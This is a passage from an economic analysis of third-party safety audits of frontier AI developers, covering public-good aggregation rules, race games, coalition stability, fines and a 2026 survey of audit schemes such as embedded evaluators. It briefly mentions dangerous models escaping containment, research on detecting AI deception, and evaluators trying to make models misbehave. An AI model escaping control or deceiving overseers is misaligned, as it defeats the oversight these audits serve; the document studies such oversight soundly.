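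| Weakest link | X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | 3 | Containment |
| Best shot | X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | 8 | Research on tests |

Verification coverage, the share of frontier development that outside bodies check, is roughly a sum. Each developer that admits auditors reduces the unexamined risk, though auditing a dangerous developer reduces it more than auditing a safe one. Containment, which means keeping dangerous models from escaping or being copied by thieves, is close to a weakest-link good. If several companies hold similar models, a thief can target the one with the worst security, however good the others' security is. Research on tests is mostly a best-shot good, meaning that the benefit depends on the best single contribution. Once one team has published a good method for detecting deception, a worse one adds little. Secret test questions are an exception, because they lose their value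 with use and several teams have to keep writing new ones.

Blomquist and colleagues classify the parts a little differently. They put monitoring under the weakest-link rule and say that every jurisdiction where AI is developed needs it. They also warn of "regulatory flight", in which developers move to places with lighter rules. If developers can move easily, a gap in coverage attracts risk as well as leaving some unexamined, so coverage starts to behave like a weakest link too.

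The rule for combining contributions affects how tempting it is to free-ride. Suppose the weakest-link rule applies, so that the ten developers' checks protect anyone only if all ten have them. Each developer gets 30 if everyone contributes 10, and nothing otherwise. A developer that drops out loses its own gain of 20, so it has no reason to free-ride, though it may still fear contributing 10 when another developer does not. Under the best-shot rule, one contribution is enough, and everyone would prefer that somebody else made it. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this on people who took turns contributing. As predicted, they free-rode least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule.

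Scott Barrett's classification, which AI Impacts reproduced in 2016, adds two kinds of good, common standards and mutual restraint. A common standard, such as a format for audit reports, needs little enforcement once enough countries use it. Mutual restraint, such as a promise not to train a certain kind of model, needs no financing but is hard to enforce. For weakest-link goods, Barrett recommends universal minimum standards and, in some cases, money for countries that can't meet them. The case for funding also applies to companies. If containment is only as good as the least secure developer's, the others may do better to pay for that developer's security than to improve their own.

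### When only careful developers join

Suppose three developers run independent risks of a catastrophic accident each year, of 1%, 1% and 10%. The chance of at least one accident is one minus the chance that all three get through the year safely:

1 − (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.90) = 11.8%

If the two careful developers join an audit regime that halves their risks, the total risk falls to 10.9%. If the careless one joins instead and halves its risk, the total falls to 6.9%. Even if audits eliminated the careful developers' risks, a 10% risk would remain, because the regime would cover two-thirds of the industry but only about a sixth of the risk.

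Careful developers are also the most likely to join a verification regime, since they have the least to change. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence that less careful developers will be hard to recruit. Participants who were behind in a simplified race chose the unsafe option more readily, and participants also took their opponent's last move into account. A company's board might behave differently, but it would face the same temptation to catch up by taking risks.

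A regime of careful developers could still be worth having if competition would otherwise make them careless. If competition raised each one's risk from 1% to 5%, the total risk would be 18.8%. An agreement that kept them at 1% would then prevent more harm than halving the careless developer's risk. Careful developers can also work out audit procedures that a legislature later imposes on everyone.

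The arithmetic so far assumes that each developer ignores what the others do. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models three labs that respond to each other. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Arriving early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. A lab counts only a third of the damage its extra speed does, because the rest falls on its two rivals, much as each of the ten developers counts only 3 of the 30.

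Gan sets the risk from an unrestrained race at 75%, a figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If one of the three labs slows to the pace that would be best for all of them together, the others also slow somewhat, and the risk falls to 57%. A rule that binds every lab lowers it to 6%, so one lab's restraint achieves about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule does. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, and Gan shows that they depend heavily on the starting risk. If the starting risk is 25%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%.

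In the same model, safety work can lose some of its benefit because it makes racing less dangerous, which leads labs to race harder. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk falls from 75% to 54%. With a common rule on speed as well, it would fall to 4%. An audit regime that makes developers spend more on safety but doesn't limit their speed may therefore lose some of its benefit.

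### Whether anyone gains enough to pay alone

Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from a public good to pay for it alone. If one of the ten developers valued each contribution at 12 instead of 3, it would pay its 10 for a net gain of 2, and the other nine would gain 3 each. The group would then have some verified safety, but only a tenth of the amount that would be best for the group.

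Blomquist and colleagues suggest that states may be in this position. A great power might set and enforce safety standards for its own benefit and protect other countries as a by-product. This is quite plausible for research on tests. Suppose a catastrophe would cost a large country $10 trillion. A programme of tests costing $100 million a year would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly risk by one in 100,000, even if the government ignored the benefits to other countries. AI Impacts similarly guessed that some government would attempt to solve the technical problem of controlling a superintelligence, provided there was no race.

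Coverage and containment are harder, because a government can't simply buy them. The United States can require audits of American companies, but it needs Beijing's consent to audit a Chinese one. If the developer with the 10% risk is abroad, a government that makes its own two developers perfectly safe only lowers the total risk from 11.8% to 10%. Blomquist and colleagues add that great powers acting separately may intensify the race, which would cancel some of the benefit.

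A leading company is in an even weaker position. It may well pay for tests that it needs anyway, and others can use them if it publishes them. But it can give auditors access only to its own work, and restraint might lose it its lead, which matters far more than an auditor's fee. A leading state is therefore probably privileged with respect to tests, meaning that it gains enough from them to provide them alone, but neither a state nor a company is privileged with respect to rivals' conduct.

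### The pollution objection

The free-riding analysis treats a dangerous developer as someone who contributes too little to a public good, which some people will find perverse. A factory that poisons a river harms the people downstream, and people don't usually describe it as failing to contribute to clean water. If unsafe AI development is the same kind of harm, the obvious remedies are taxes and liability. In that case, calling safety a public good spreads the blame for what a few companies do across all of humanity.

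*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI firms capture large private gains without bearing the full costs they impose on others. The 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) assigned primary responsibility for most risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

Blomquist and colleagues take the worry seriously. They point out that developing countries in the climate negotiations feared emissions limits would hold back their industrial growth, which led to the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". They also see an advantage in building national and regional safety regimes first, because an identifiable authority then stays responsible at each level.

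Developers face the same incentives under both descriptions, though. Suppose a developer that skips its checks does harm worth 3 to each of the ten developers, itself included. It saves 10 and causes harm of 30, of which 27 falls on others. The best outcome and the temptation to avoid paying are the same as in the public-good version. If a court or a tax office charged the developer those 27, it would pay for the checks.

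If developers are entitled to take risks, people who want safety have to pay them to be careful, but if the public is entitled to safety, developers have to pay for the checks or the damage. Samuelson's rule doesn't settle which of them has the entitlement. The objection seems right here, because developers chose to build the systems that create the danger, and they collect the revenue.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models AI providers and the firms that buy from them, and compares two ways a regulator could increase spending on safety. Audits and fines need no public money, but they reduce profits and might slow adoption. Subsidies raise both safety spending and profits, but someone has to fund them.

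Liability is least reliable for the worst risks, because it needs a victim who can sue, a cause that a court can trace and a defendant who can pay, and a large enough catastrophe might leave none of these. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that liability can still deter developers beforehand, but accepts that enforcement fails after an existential disaster. This limit is a reason to check models before release as well as hold developers liable afterwards.

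Somebody also has to invent the tests for AI, and no single developer has much reason to do so, just as no single factory has much reason to develop the instruments and methods that air-pollution law depends on. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) accordingly uses both models. It calls for liability rules for firms that deploy unverified AI agents, since those firms keep the gains and pass on the risk. It also calls for governments to treat the infrastructure for verification as a public good. It seems best for developers to answer for the dangers they create and for public money to support the tests that everyone needs.

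### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Another objection is that developers, unlike a factory that pollutes a town downstream, would themselves die in a real AI catastrophe. If they bear enough of the risk, they may be careful without being forced to.

The ten developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the others do, each does better by not paying, though all of them would prefer everyone paying to no one paying. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that a race to superintelligence is a prisoner's dilemma only if the risk is low. In its model, two sides each decide whether to build or pause. If neither builds, nothing changes. If both build, each is equally likely to win. With probability p, the winner loses control of its AI and both sides lose D. Otherwise, the winner gains W and the loser loses W.

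A side that builds while its rival pauses can expect (1 − p)W − pD. This is worse than the zero it would get from a mutual pause once p exceeds W/(W + D). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. With W = 10 and D = 90, one side's expected payoffs are:

| What happens | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| This side builds, the rival pauses | 5 | −10 |
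| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |
| This side pauses, the rival builds | −14 | −26 |

At 5%, building is better whatever the rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, each side wants to pause if the other pauses and to build if the other builds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. The ten developers play the same game under the weakest-link rule, where each is willing to pay if it can count on the rest to pay.

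Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result for two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and when the leading firm gets ahead of that research, a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible. If the risk is low, the firms can't sustain a slow pace. If it is high, unrestrained racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. At intermediate risk, racing and restraint are both stable. The danger outweighs what the firms would gain by speeding up together, but not what one firm gains by keeping up with a rival that is speeding anyway.

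Tan replies that a shared catastrophe doesn't deter anyone once a race is under way. In the table, at p = 20%, a side whose rival is building gets −18 by building and −26 by pausing, so building is better by 8. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the payoffs would be −180 and −188, and the difference would still be 8. Both sides suffer the catastrophe whichever of them causes it, so its size doesn't affect the difference. In Tan's model, a worse shared catastrophe even widens the range of conditions in which rational players deploy a system at an expected loss.

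The essay and Tan can both be right, because the catastrophe affects the choice of a side that expects its rival to pause but cancels out for one that expects its rival to build. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, found that cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan draws a similar distinction here, saying that the study models the choice of whether to start racing. Developers are already racing, which favours Tan's version, although they can choose again with each new generation of models.

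The cancellation also depends on the essay's assumption that only the first superintelligence matters, so that a second racer adds no risk. Suppose instead that each side's AI has its own 20% chance of causing doom. If both build, the risk is 36% and each side's expected payoff is −32.4, which is worse than the −26 it gets by pausing alone. Pausing is then better whatever the rival does. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on the technology. Separate risks could be the better assumption for today's models, any of which might cause an accident, and the essay's assumption could be better for a system powerful enough to stop all later ones.

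Rivals can also be in different positions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leading state and a laggard. Depending on conditions, both pause, both race, or both would pause if they trusted each other. In a fourth case, called "subversion", the leader is worried enough to pause, but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. An agreement would then lose the party most likely to cut corners, as with the developer whose risk is 10%.

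The objection therefore holds only for some risks. A developer would bear a large part of the harm from human extinction, but much less of the harm from a cyberattack that does billions of dollars of damage to other people, after which the developer pays a fine and loses some customers. The prisoner's dilemma remains a good description for harms that developers would survive.

An audit regime serves a different purpose in each game. In a prisoner's dilemma, a side that knows its rival is complying still gains by cheating, so verification has to come with penalties or payments. In a stag hunt, a side that knows its rival has stopped has reason enough to stop too. Speed also matters, because in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint can break down if firms take too long to discover what their rivals have built in private. Auditors who promptly report a developer's internal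 progress could help sustain that restraint.

### Levies, matching and assurance contracts

The simplest remedy for free-riding is a levy. If a government charges each of the ten developers 10 and spends the money on checks, each ends up 20 better off. All ten could sensibly lobby for such a law while refusing to pay without it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes a similar point about compulsory insurance, which might raise AI companies' profits by preventing an accident that would destroy public trust in the whole industry, as Three Mile Island threatened to do for nuclear power.

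Earmarked charges have a precedent in Canada, where a levy on cassettes and CDs goes to artists. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) cites this levy and proposes a royalty on AI revenue to support the people whose work trains the models. A similar charge could pay for shared tests and for training auditors. But developers with the same revenue would pay the same amount, however careful they were. To change how developers behave, the charge would have to rise with the danger they create, and a government would need audits to measure that danger.

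Matching lowers the price of contributing. A developer in the example gets 3 worth of safety from each 10 it spends, so a subsidy of slightly more than 7 would make contributing worthwhile. Developers could also match each other. If three of them promise to spend 10 each whenever a fourth does, the fourth gets 12 worth of safety for its 10. But the three promises must be binding from the start, because each of the three would gain by breaking its promise once the fourth had paid.

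Tan also suggests making the winner share its gains, which would give rivals less reason to deploy first. In the essay's model, halving both the winner's gain and the loser's loss means the race becomes a stag hunt at a 5.3% risk of doom rather than 10%.

An assurance contract takes effect only if enough parties sign it. Suppose each of the ten developers agrees to pay 10 only if the other nine do. Nobody then risks paying alone, and a developer that refuses gives up a gain of 20. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) recommends a similar arrangement for the United States and China, in which one state credibly commits to restraint on condition that the other does the same. The parties still have to verify that every signatory complies, since one that cheats in secret gets the benefit without doing its share.

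A contract that requires every signature lets any developer block the deal, including the most dangerous developer. The ten could instead require only eight signatures, in which case each signatory would gain 14 and each of the two holdouts would gain 24 without contributing. A signatory might then consider leaving too. Under the contract, its departure would cancel the deal, but the remaining seven would each still gain 11 by carrying on, so it might not expect them to cancel.

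## When a developer gains by joining an audit regime, and when by leaving

An assurance contract fails if its signatories would rather carry on than cancel when one of them leaves, because nobody can make them cancel. Similarly, nobody can make a developer stay in an opt-in regime, which developers join and leave by choice, so such a regime lasts only while its members prefer to be in it. Two branches of economics deal with this problem, and both apply here because an audit regime produces some goods that members can keep to themselves and some that they can't. The theory of clubs covers the first kind, and the theory of self-enforcing agreements, which economists worked out mainly for environmental treaties, covers the second.

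### Why a club may stop admitting members

James Buchanan set out the theory of clubs in 1965. Essential Scholars' *Clubs and Externalities* (2023) opens with his remark that "few, if any, goods satisfy the conditions of extreme collectiveness". Many goods lie between a loaf of bread and national defence, and a limited group can share them. When a swimming club admits one more person, everyone's fee falls but the pool gets more crowded. The members do best to keep admitting people until the extra crowding would outweigh the saving on fees. They also have to decide how large a pool to build, and the two decisions depend on each other because a larger pool costs more but holds more people before it gets crowded.

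Suppose that developers split the $36 million annual cost of a stock of secret tests, and that each member lengthens the queue for auditors, which costs every member $1 million a year. With four members, each bears $9 million for the tests and $4 million for the delay, a total of $13 million. The total falls to $12 million with six members but rises to $13.6 million with ten. Even if there were ten developers, the members would therefore stop at six. People outside the regime would want the other four to join, because an unaudited model can endanger them too.

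In *Green Clubs*, van 't Veld and Kotchen (2010) found the same conflict in schemes that let companies display an eco-label if they meet an environmental standard. Only members can use the label's reputation, but everybody gets the cleaner environment. Crowding is a reason to limit membership, and the environmental benefit is a reason to expand it. An industry association will probably give more weight to crowding, and an environmental group to the environmental benefit. A government usually has to treat applicants equally, so it can't turn companies away just to limit crowding.

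Potoski and Prakash (2003) explain that a company that could behave well on its own would still join such a scheme because membership gives it the club's reputation. A careful AI developer has the same reason to join.

### Four members and six free-riders

Members of an audit regime can't keep a lower risk of catastrophe to themselves, so club theory doesn't explain who would pay for it. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied agreements that must survive without a third party to enforce them. In *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, Barrett describes an agreement as stable if no member wishes to withdraw and no outsider wishes to join. According to Finus (2008), in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*, this test goes back to a 1983 paper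 on cartels by d'Aspremont and colleagues. Cartels have a similar problem because a company outside the cartel enjoys the high price without cutting its own output.

In the earlier example, each of the ten developers can pay 10 for checks that are worth 3 to each of the ten. Barrett usually assumes that members act as a group, so here they pay only when doing so benefits them jointly. If s members pay, each member gains 3s − 10 and each outsider gains 3s.

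| Members | Each member gains | Each outsider gains | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 (checks would lose them 1 each, so they don't pay) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 80 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 100 |
| 9 | 17 | 27 | 180 |
| 10 | 20 | none left | 200 |

Only the regime with four members is stable. If one of the four leaves, the other three stop contributing, and the leaver's gain falls from 2 to 0. If an outsider joins, its gain falls from 12 to 5. In any larger regime, a member gains 7 by leaving, because the others keep contributing. The stable regime therefore produces a total gain of 80 out of a possible 200, and most of the 80 goes to developers that contribute nothing.

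McEvoy and Stranlund (2016), in *Inequality Aversion and Coalition Formation*, give the general rule for this kind of example. The stable number of members is the cost of contributing divided by what one contribution is worth to each party, rounded up to a whole number. Here that is 10/3, which rounds up to 4. Barrett pointed out in the 1990s that, under this rule, cooperation attracts the most members when it achieves the least. If each developer's checks were worth only 1.1 to each of the ten, all ten would join, but they would gain just 1 each. If the checks were worth 6, only two would join, and the group would get 100 out of a possible 500.

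Letting members choose how much to contribute doesn't help much. In Barrett's report for the FAO, ten countries each decide how much pollution to cut. Three join the agreement, and the total benefit rises from 38,000 to 57,200, compared with 200,000 if all ten cooperated. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) derives the same limit of three. In a group of m members, a country that leaves saves (m − 1)²/2, in suitable units, and loses m − 1, because each of the others cuts its pollution by one unit less. With three members, both figures are 2. With four, a country gains by leaving, because it saves 4.5 and loses 3.

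Actual agreements are often much larger. Nearly every country belongs to the Paris Agreement on climate change, for example. Barrett asked whether two earlier environmental treaties, each with about 150 signatories, achieved full cooperation or merely codified what countries would have done anyway. Similarly, an audit regime that every developer has joined may have solved the free-rider problem, or it may require very little.

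### How firm the number four is

The four-member regime is fragile. If one member leaves by mistake and the other three carry on as before, those three end up worse off than if the regime had never existed. McEvoy and Stranlund found in laboratory experiments that people were less likely to form a profitable group when free-riders would earn much more than members. The students in such experiments may resent free-riders, but a company has a more practical reason to care, since a competitor that saves $10 million on checks can spend it on computing power.

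Who joins also depends on the order of decisions. If the ten developers choose one after another, the first six refuse and the last four join, because each of those four knows the regime will fail without it. Every developer would therefore like to announce early and convincingly that it will never join.

*A proposal for the reform of the Kyoto Protocol* (Karp and Zhao, 2006) makes a more basic criticism. The standard model assumes that members do whatever is best for the group, even if that means they all stop contributing when too few are left. The paper argues that real agreements don't work like this. If members instead commit to a fixed obligation, the stable number of members is typically zero. In the example, a member that leaves always saves 7 if the others are bound to keep contributing, so the regime of four is unstable too. Most audit rules resemble a fixed obligation more than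 a joint decision, so even four members may be optimistic.

*On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2010) reports a laboratory experiment in which asking less of members did not attract more of them. Groups did better when each member could propose a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal became binding. People seem to accept terms more readily when they have helped to set them.

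### A benefit for members only

An outsider that joins the regime of four, or any larger one, gives up 7, so a members-only benefit worth at least 7 would lead every developer to join. The benefit could be market access or legal protection, such as a limit on damages for developers that have passed an audit. If the benefit is worth 10, a member of the full regime gets 30 in total, 20 from the checks and 10 from the benefit. If it leaves, it gets only 27, from the other nine developers' checks.

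A smaller benefit can reduce membership. If each member gets 5, two developers are enough to make the checks worthwhile, because each gains 6 − 10 + 5 = 1. A third would gain 4 by joining but 6 by staying out. The stable regime shrinks from four members to two because the benefit makes the remaining members willing to continue with less help, and the outsiders know this. Karp and Zhao point out that, in the standard model generally, reducing the burden of membership can reduce the number of members. A small reward for joining an audit regime could therefore be worse than none, at least if developers are as calculating as the model assumes.

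The benefit must also come from someone who can withhold it. Developers can share tests with each other, but only governments can close a market, as the Venice signatories suggested, or change the law on damages.

### Nordhaus's climate club

The best-known proposal of this kind is in *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015), which suggests that a group of countries agree on a minimum carbon price, such as $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, and charge a small tariff on all imports from countries outside the group. The tariff applies however cleanly the goods were produced, because its purpose is to make countries join.

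Nordhaus simulated the choices of 15 regions under 44 versions of the club, combining four carbon prices with tariffs from 0% to 10%. Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At a carbon price of $25, a 3% tariff was enough to achieve all the possible gains from cooperation, and at $50, a 5% tariff achieved nearly all of them. At $100 the club mostly failed, because cutting emissions was so expensive that most regions preferred to pay the tariff. The penalty was also small because few members were there to charge it.

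The calculation for the United States shows that a tariff on non-members can make joining worthwhile. Suppose the other rich countries have joined a club with a $25 carbon price. Without a tariff, the United States is $8.2 billion a year better off staying out. With a 4% tariff, it is $44.1 billion better off joining, because it avoids the tariff and collects revenue from charging it to others.

Nordhaus calls such a tariff an external penalty because it comes from outside the problem the agreement is meant to solve. With an internal penalty, members would emit more whenever another country did, which would hurt the members too. Developers that stopped checking their own models to punish a leaver would also hurt themselves, so loss of market access is a better threat.

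In Nordhaus's model, a small tariff makes the countries that charge it richer, so they have a reason to keep charging it. But a government that bans a popular unaudited AI model collects no revenue and annoys the model's users, so it may lift the ban if the model is good enough. A fee on unaudited models would be closer to Nordhaus's design, and governments might find it easier to maintain.

The simulations also assume that outsiders don't retaliate. Nordhaus wanted to change international trade law to forbid retaliation, since the tariffs would otherwise conflict with existing treaties. A state whose leading developer lost access to foreign markets might well respond by closing its own markets.

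Another result carries over to AI fairly directly. Canada joined in 88% of the versions with a tariff, and South Africa in 45%. South Africa has a carbon-intensive economy, so it had to choose between expensive emissions cuts and costly tariffs. A developer with poor safety practices would face a similar choice, and a penalty just large enough to bring in careful developers would probably not be enough to make it join.

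### Cheating from the inside

Developers may also join to get the benefit and then skip the checks. Finus treats staying out and breaking the rules as separate kinds of free-riding and notes that most models cover only one of them. Harstad gives two reasons why compliance can be harder to achieve than participation. Parties decide whether to join at the start but must choose every day whether to comply. Others can also respond at once to a party that refuses to join, but they keep cooperating with a cheat until they discover the cheating.

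In the example, a developer that secretly skips its checks comes out 7 ahead. If auditors catch half of all cheats and those developers lose the members' benefit, cheating costs half the benefit on average. The benefit then has to be worth at least 14 to keep members honest:

chance of getting caught × benefit ≥ 7

With a benefit of 10, every developer would join but none would comply, because a member that cheats gains 7 and loses an average of 5. The regime would look like a complete success from outside, with all ten developers as members, but it would produce no safety. The public might even be worse off than with the regime of four honest members, which does some checking.

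With the benefit fixed at 10, auditors would have to catch 70% of cheats instead of 50%. Better detection can therefore substitute for a larger reward, but auditors need a reason to improve. *Both eyes open* (Bova and colleagues, 2024) models 50 AI companies and 50 auditors, each of which decides whether to invest in high-quality methods. If auditors are paid for each violation they catch, companies that face a good auditor behave safely, so the auditor finds nothing, earns nothing and stops investing. The paper recommends paying auditors by default and withholding the money if evidence emerges that they missed something they should have caught. In its model, companies have to accept an audit. In an opt-in regime, a better auditor could also drive away companies with something to hide.

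### Punishing honest members

Auditors also wrongly accuse some honest members of cheating. Suppose members keep their benefit of 10 but pay a fine if accused, and auditors accuse half of the cheats and 10% of honest members. Cheating then raises a member's chance of being fined by only 40 percentage points, so the fine has to be at least 17.5 to deter it. But an honest member gains only 3 from the regime before any fines, so if the fine is above 30, a 10% chance of paying it outweighs that gain and the member leaves.

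Any fine between 17.5 and 30 deters cheating without driving out honest members. If auditors wrongly accuse 20% of honest members, no fine can do both, because deterring cheating would take a fine of at least 23.3 and honest members would leave at anything above 15. A government that raised the fine in response to cheating would then only make members leave faster.

In 2026 someone with no formal training in game theory posted a similar model on an online forum. Its numbers are invented, but it is a useful illustration. In the model, honest membership is worth 0.48 to a developer and costs it 0.20. Auditors catch 50% of cheats and wrongly punish 6% of honest members. The fine has to be between about 1.0 and 4.7 on the same scale. Membership also becomes more valuable as the regime covers more of the industry. With a fine of 1.46, a developer gains by joining only once auditors credibly cover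 more than 36% of frontier AI capacity. A new regime would therefore need another way to attract its first members, even if it could sustain itself later.

Reducing wrongful accusations makes honest developers more willing to join an audit regime and makes cheating less attractive relative to complying. A larger fine can only make cheating less attractive. Funding an appeals process or a second test may therefore help the regime more than harsher penalties would.

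### Leaving when the stakes rise

A developer might join in good faith and later find that membership costs more than it expected. With a benefit of 10, staying is worthwhile as long as the checks cost less than 13. If a competitor is about to release a rival product and waiting for the auditors would cost another 8, the developer gains 5 by leaving. This is most likely when it has a valuable new model, which may also be its most dangerous. A long notice period would help, because the auditors could finish checking that model before the developer left.

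Karp and Zhao propose a different way to deal with unexpected costs, which is to let members pay a fee to skip their obligation. The regime divides the fees equally among all members, including those that paid. This protects members from very high costs and can also make the regime larger. Each payer gets back a smaller share of its own fee when there are more members, so skipping becomes more expensive as the regime grows.

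If the ten developers get no other benefit from membership, skipping the checks saves each of them 7. After the refund, a fee of 7.8 for skipping costs a developer 7.02 if there are ten members but only 6.93 if there are nine. All ten members therefore do the checks, but if one left, the other nine would start skipping. The leaver would lose its whole gain of 20, so it stays. By the same reasoning, a fee of 8.1 produces a stable regime of eight members, and a fee of 9 produces one of five.

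But the fee has to fall within a narrow range. Below about 7.78 nobody does the checks, and above 7.875 the regime no longer holds all ten. Karp and Zhao say it would be unreasonable to expect such a simple change to solve free-riding. The fee also suits AI less well than it suits their climate example. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever country emits it, but AI models differ greatly in how dangerous they are, so a developer might pay to skip the audit that mattered most.

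### Whether staying out looks like an admission

Developers might submit to audits without any special benefit if refusing made them look unsafe. Economists call this argument unravelling. Imagine ten developers whose models have risks of 1%, 2% and so on up to 10%. Customers prefer safer models but can't see the risks, so they assume that any unaudited developer has the average risk, 5.5%. The five safest developers then gain by getting audited. Customers now know that the other five average 8%, so the developers at 6% and 7% get audited too. The remaining three average 9%, so the developer at 8% gets audited, and then the one at 9% does. Only the riskiest developer is left unaudited, and customers can infer that its risk is 10%.

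The argument holds only if audits are cheap and developers can't fake the results. Customers must also know that a developer could have been audited, draw the right conclusion when it wasn't, and care enough to change what they buy.

Cost alone can stop the process early. Suppose an audit is worth its price only if it shows that a developer is more than 2 percentage points safer than customers would otherwise assume. The developers at 1%, 2% and 3% get audited first, then the one at 4%, then the one at 5%. The remaining five average 8%, and the safest of them, at 6%, is exactly 2 points below that average, so it stays out. The half of developers that remain unaudited account for 40 of the 55 percentage points of risk.

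A developer may have an innocent reason for refusing an audit, such as protecting trade secrets. As long as customers find that reason believable, they can infer little from the refusal. Secure enclaves could make the reason less believable. A developer that has never tested its model for some danger can also truthfully say that it knows of no problem.

The condition about customers is probably the weakest. Van 't Veld and Kotchen assume that buyers of green products get a personal benefit, such as better health or a good feeling, and will pay extra for it. A customer who picks a safer AI model may likewise avoid bad advice or a leak of personal data. But if the danger is a catastrophe, that customer pays all of any extra price and gets a tiny share of the benefit, so customers have the same reason to free-ride as developers do. Market pressure should therefore work quite well for safety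 that is nearly a private good and badly for safety that everyone shares.

The riskiest developers have the least to gain from an audit. Some may not depend on customers, for example if a military or a patient investor funds them. A government can put more pressure on these developers, without relying on customers, by treating every unaudited model as if it had failed an audit. A developer with a 10% risk would still gain nothing from an honest audit, but it could gain by making its model safer first.

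### What a leaver takes with it

In the example, a developer that quits the full regime loses the members' benefit but keeps the benefit of 27 it gets from the other nine developers' checks. Freedom to leave shows that membership is excludable, but whether outsiders share the safety that members produce depends on what the audits prevent. A developer that leaves still benefits if the audits prevent a pandemic. But if auditors mostly find software flaws and warn only members, it loses that protection, and this part of the safety is a club good.

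## How audit schemes admit, bind and release developers

By the end of 2026, developers had several ways to submit to outside auditors, some working and others only proposed. In September, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with roughly the same access as its employees. Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what would make such evaluators credible. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an industry body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Connecticut has passed a law that gives developers some help in court if they volunteer for certification. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers.

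| | Anthropic's embedded evaluators | AI Evaluator Forum's conditions | Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Connecticut's certification pilot | FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Working since autumn | Open letter | Planned | Enacted | Not law |
| Who may join | Anthropic alone, though others can copy it | All frontier developers | Undecided, but probably not Meta at first | Developers that volunteer | The largest frontier developers, which have no choice |
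| What auditors can examine | Models, training and safety procedures, with access like an employee's | Whatever senior risk staff can see, except customers' data | Undecided | Whether the developer meets the verifier's standard | The developer's risk management |
| Who sees the findings | Anyone, apart from redacted details | Anyone, after a time-limited chance to redact | Not announced | Courts can weigh the certificate | Federal overseers |
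| Who pays | Anthropic pays Accenture, one of its evaluators | Anyone, if the money doesn't depend on the findings | Not announced | Usually the developer | Usually the developer |
| What follows from failure | Bad publicity | Nothing | Powers not set out | No certificate | Federal overseers hear of it |
| What leaving costs | Reputation | Nothing | Not announced | The help in court | Breaking the law |

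### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the pledge on 12 September, in a week when a researcher's resignation from the company had set off public alarm about human extinction. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) lists the terms. Evaluators would get desks, access badges and a view of the company's training and safety procedures. They could publish their main findings without editorial control from Anthropic and tell the public what access they had and hadn't received. Amodei wanted every frontier developer to make the same commitment but didn't make Anthropic's conditional on theirs.

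An assurance contract would have been safer for Anthropic. By going first, it took on the burden of scrutiny while its competitors stayed free to benefit without doing the same. Elon Musk and Sam Altman expressed support within hours, but expressing support is easy. Ough suggests the pledge could last because embedded evaluators might help the companies avoid legislation. If they do, though, every developer escapes the legislation, including those that never admitted an evaluator. Freedom from regulation is then a public good within the industry too, and each developer has the usual reason to let others admit the evaluators who secure it.

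On 18 September, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will try to make Anthropic's models misbehave, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that working inside the company lets evaluators watch a model take shape in training, follow decisions about how to build and release it, and talk to staff directly. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive employee-like access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the biosecurity organisation SecureBio as an evaluator and mentions early talks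 with several others.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, a combined average of at least $400 million a year. Other developers could benefit if the people Accenture trains go on to examine other companies, because that would relieve the shortage of auditors that holds back every audit scheme. If those people only ever work at Anthropic, other developers will find it no easier to hire auditors.

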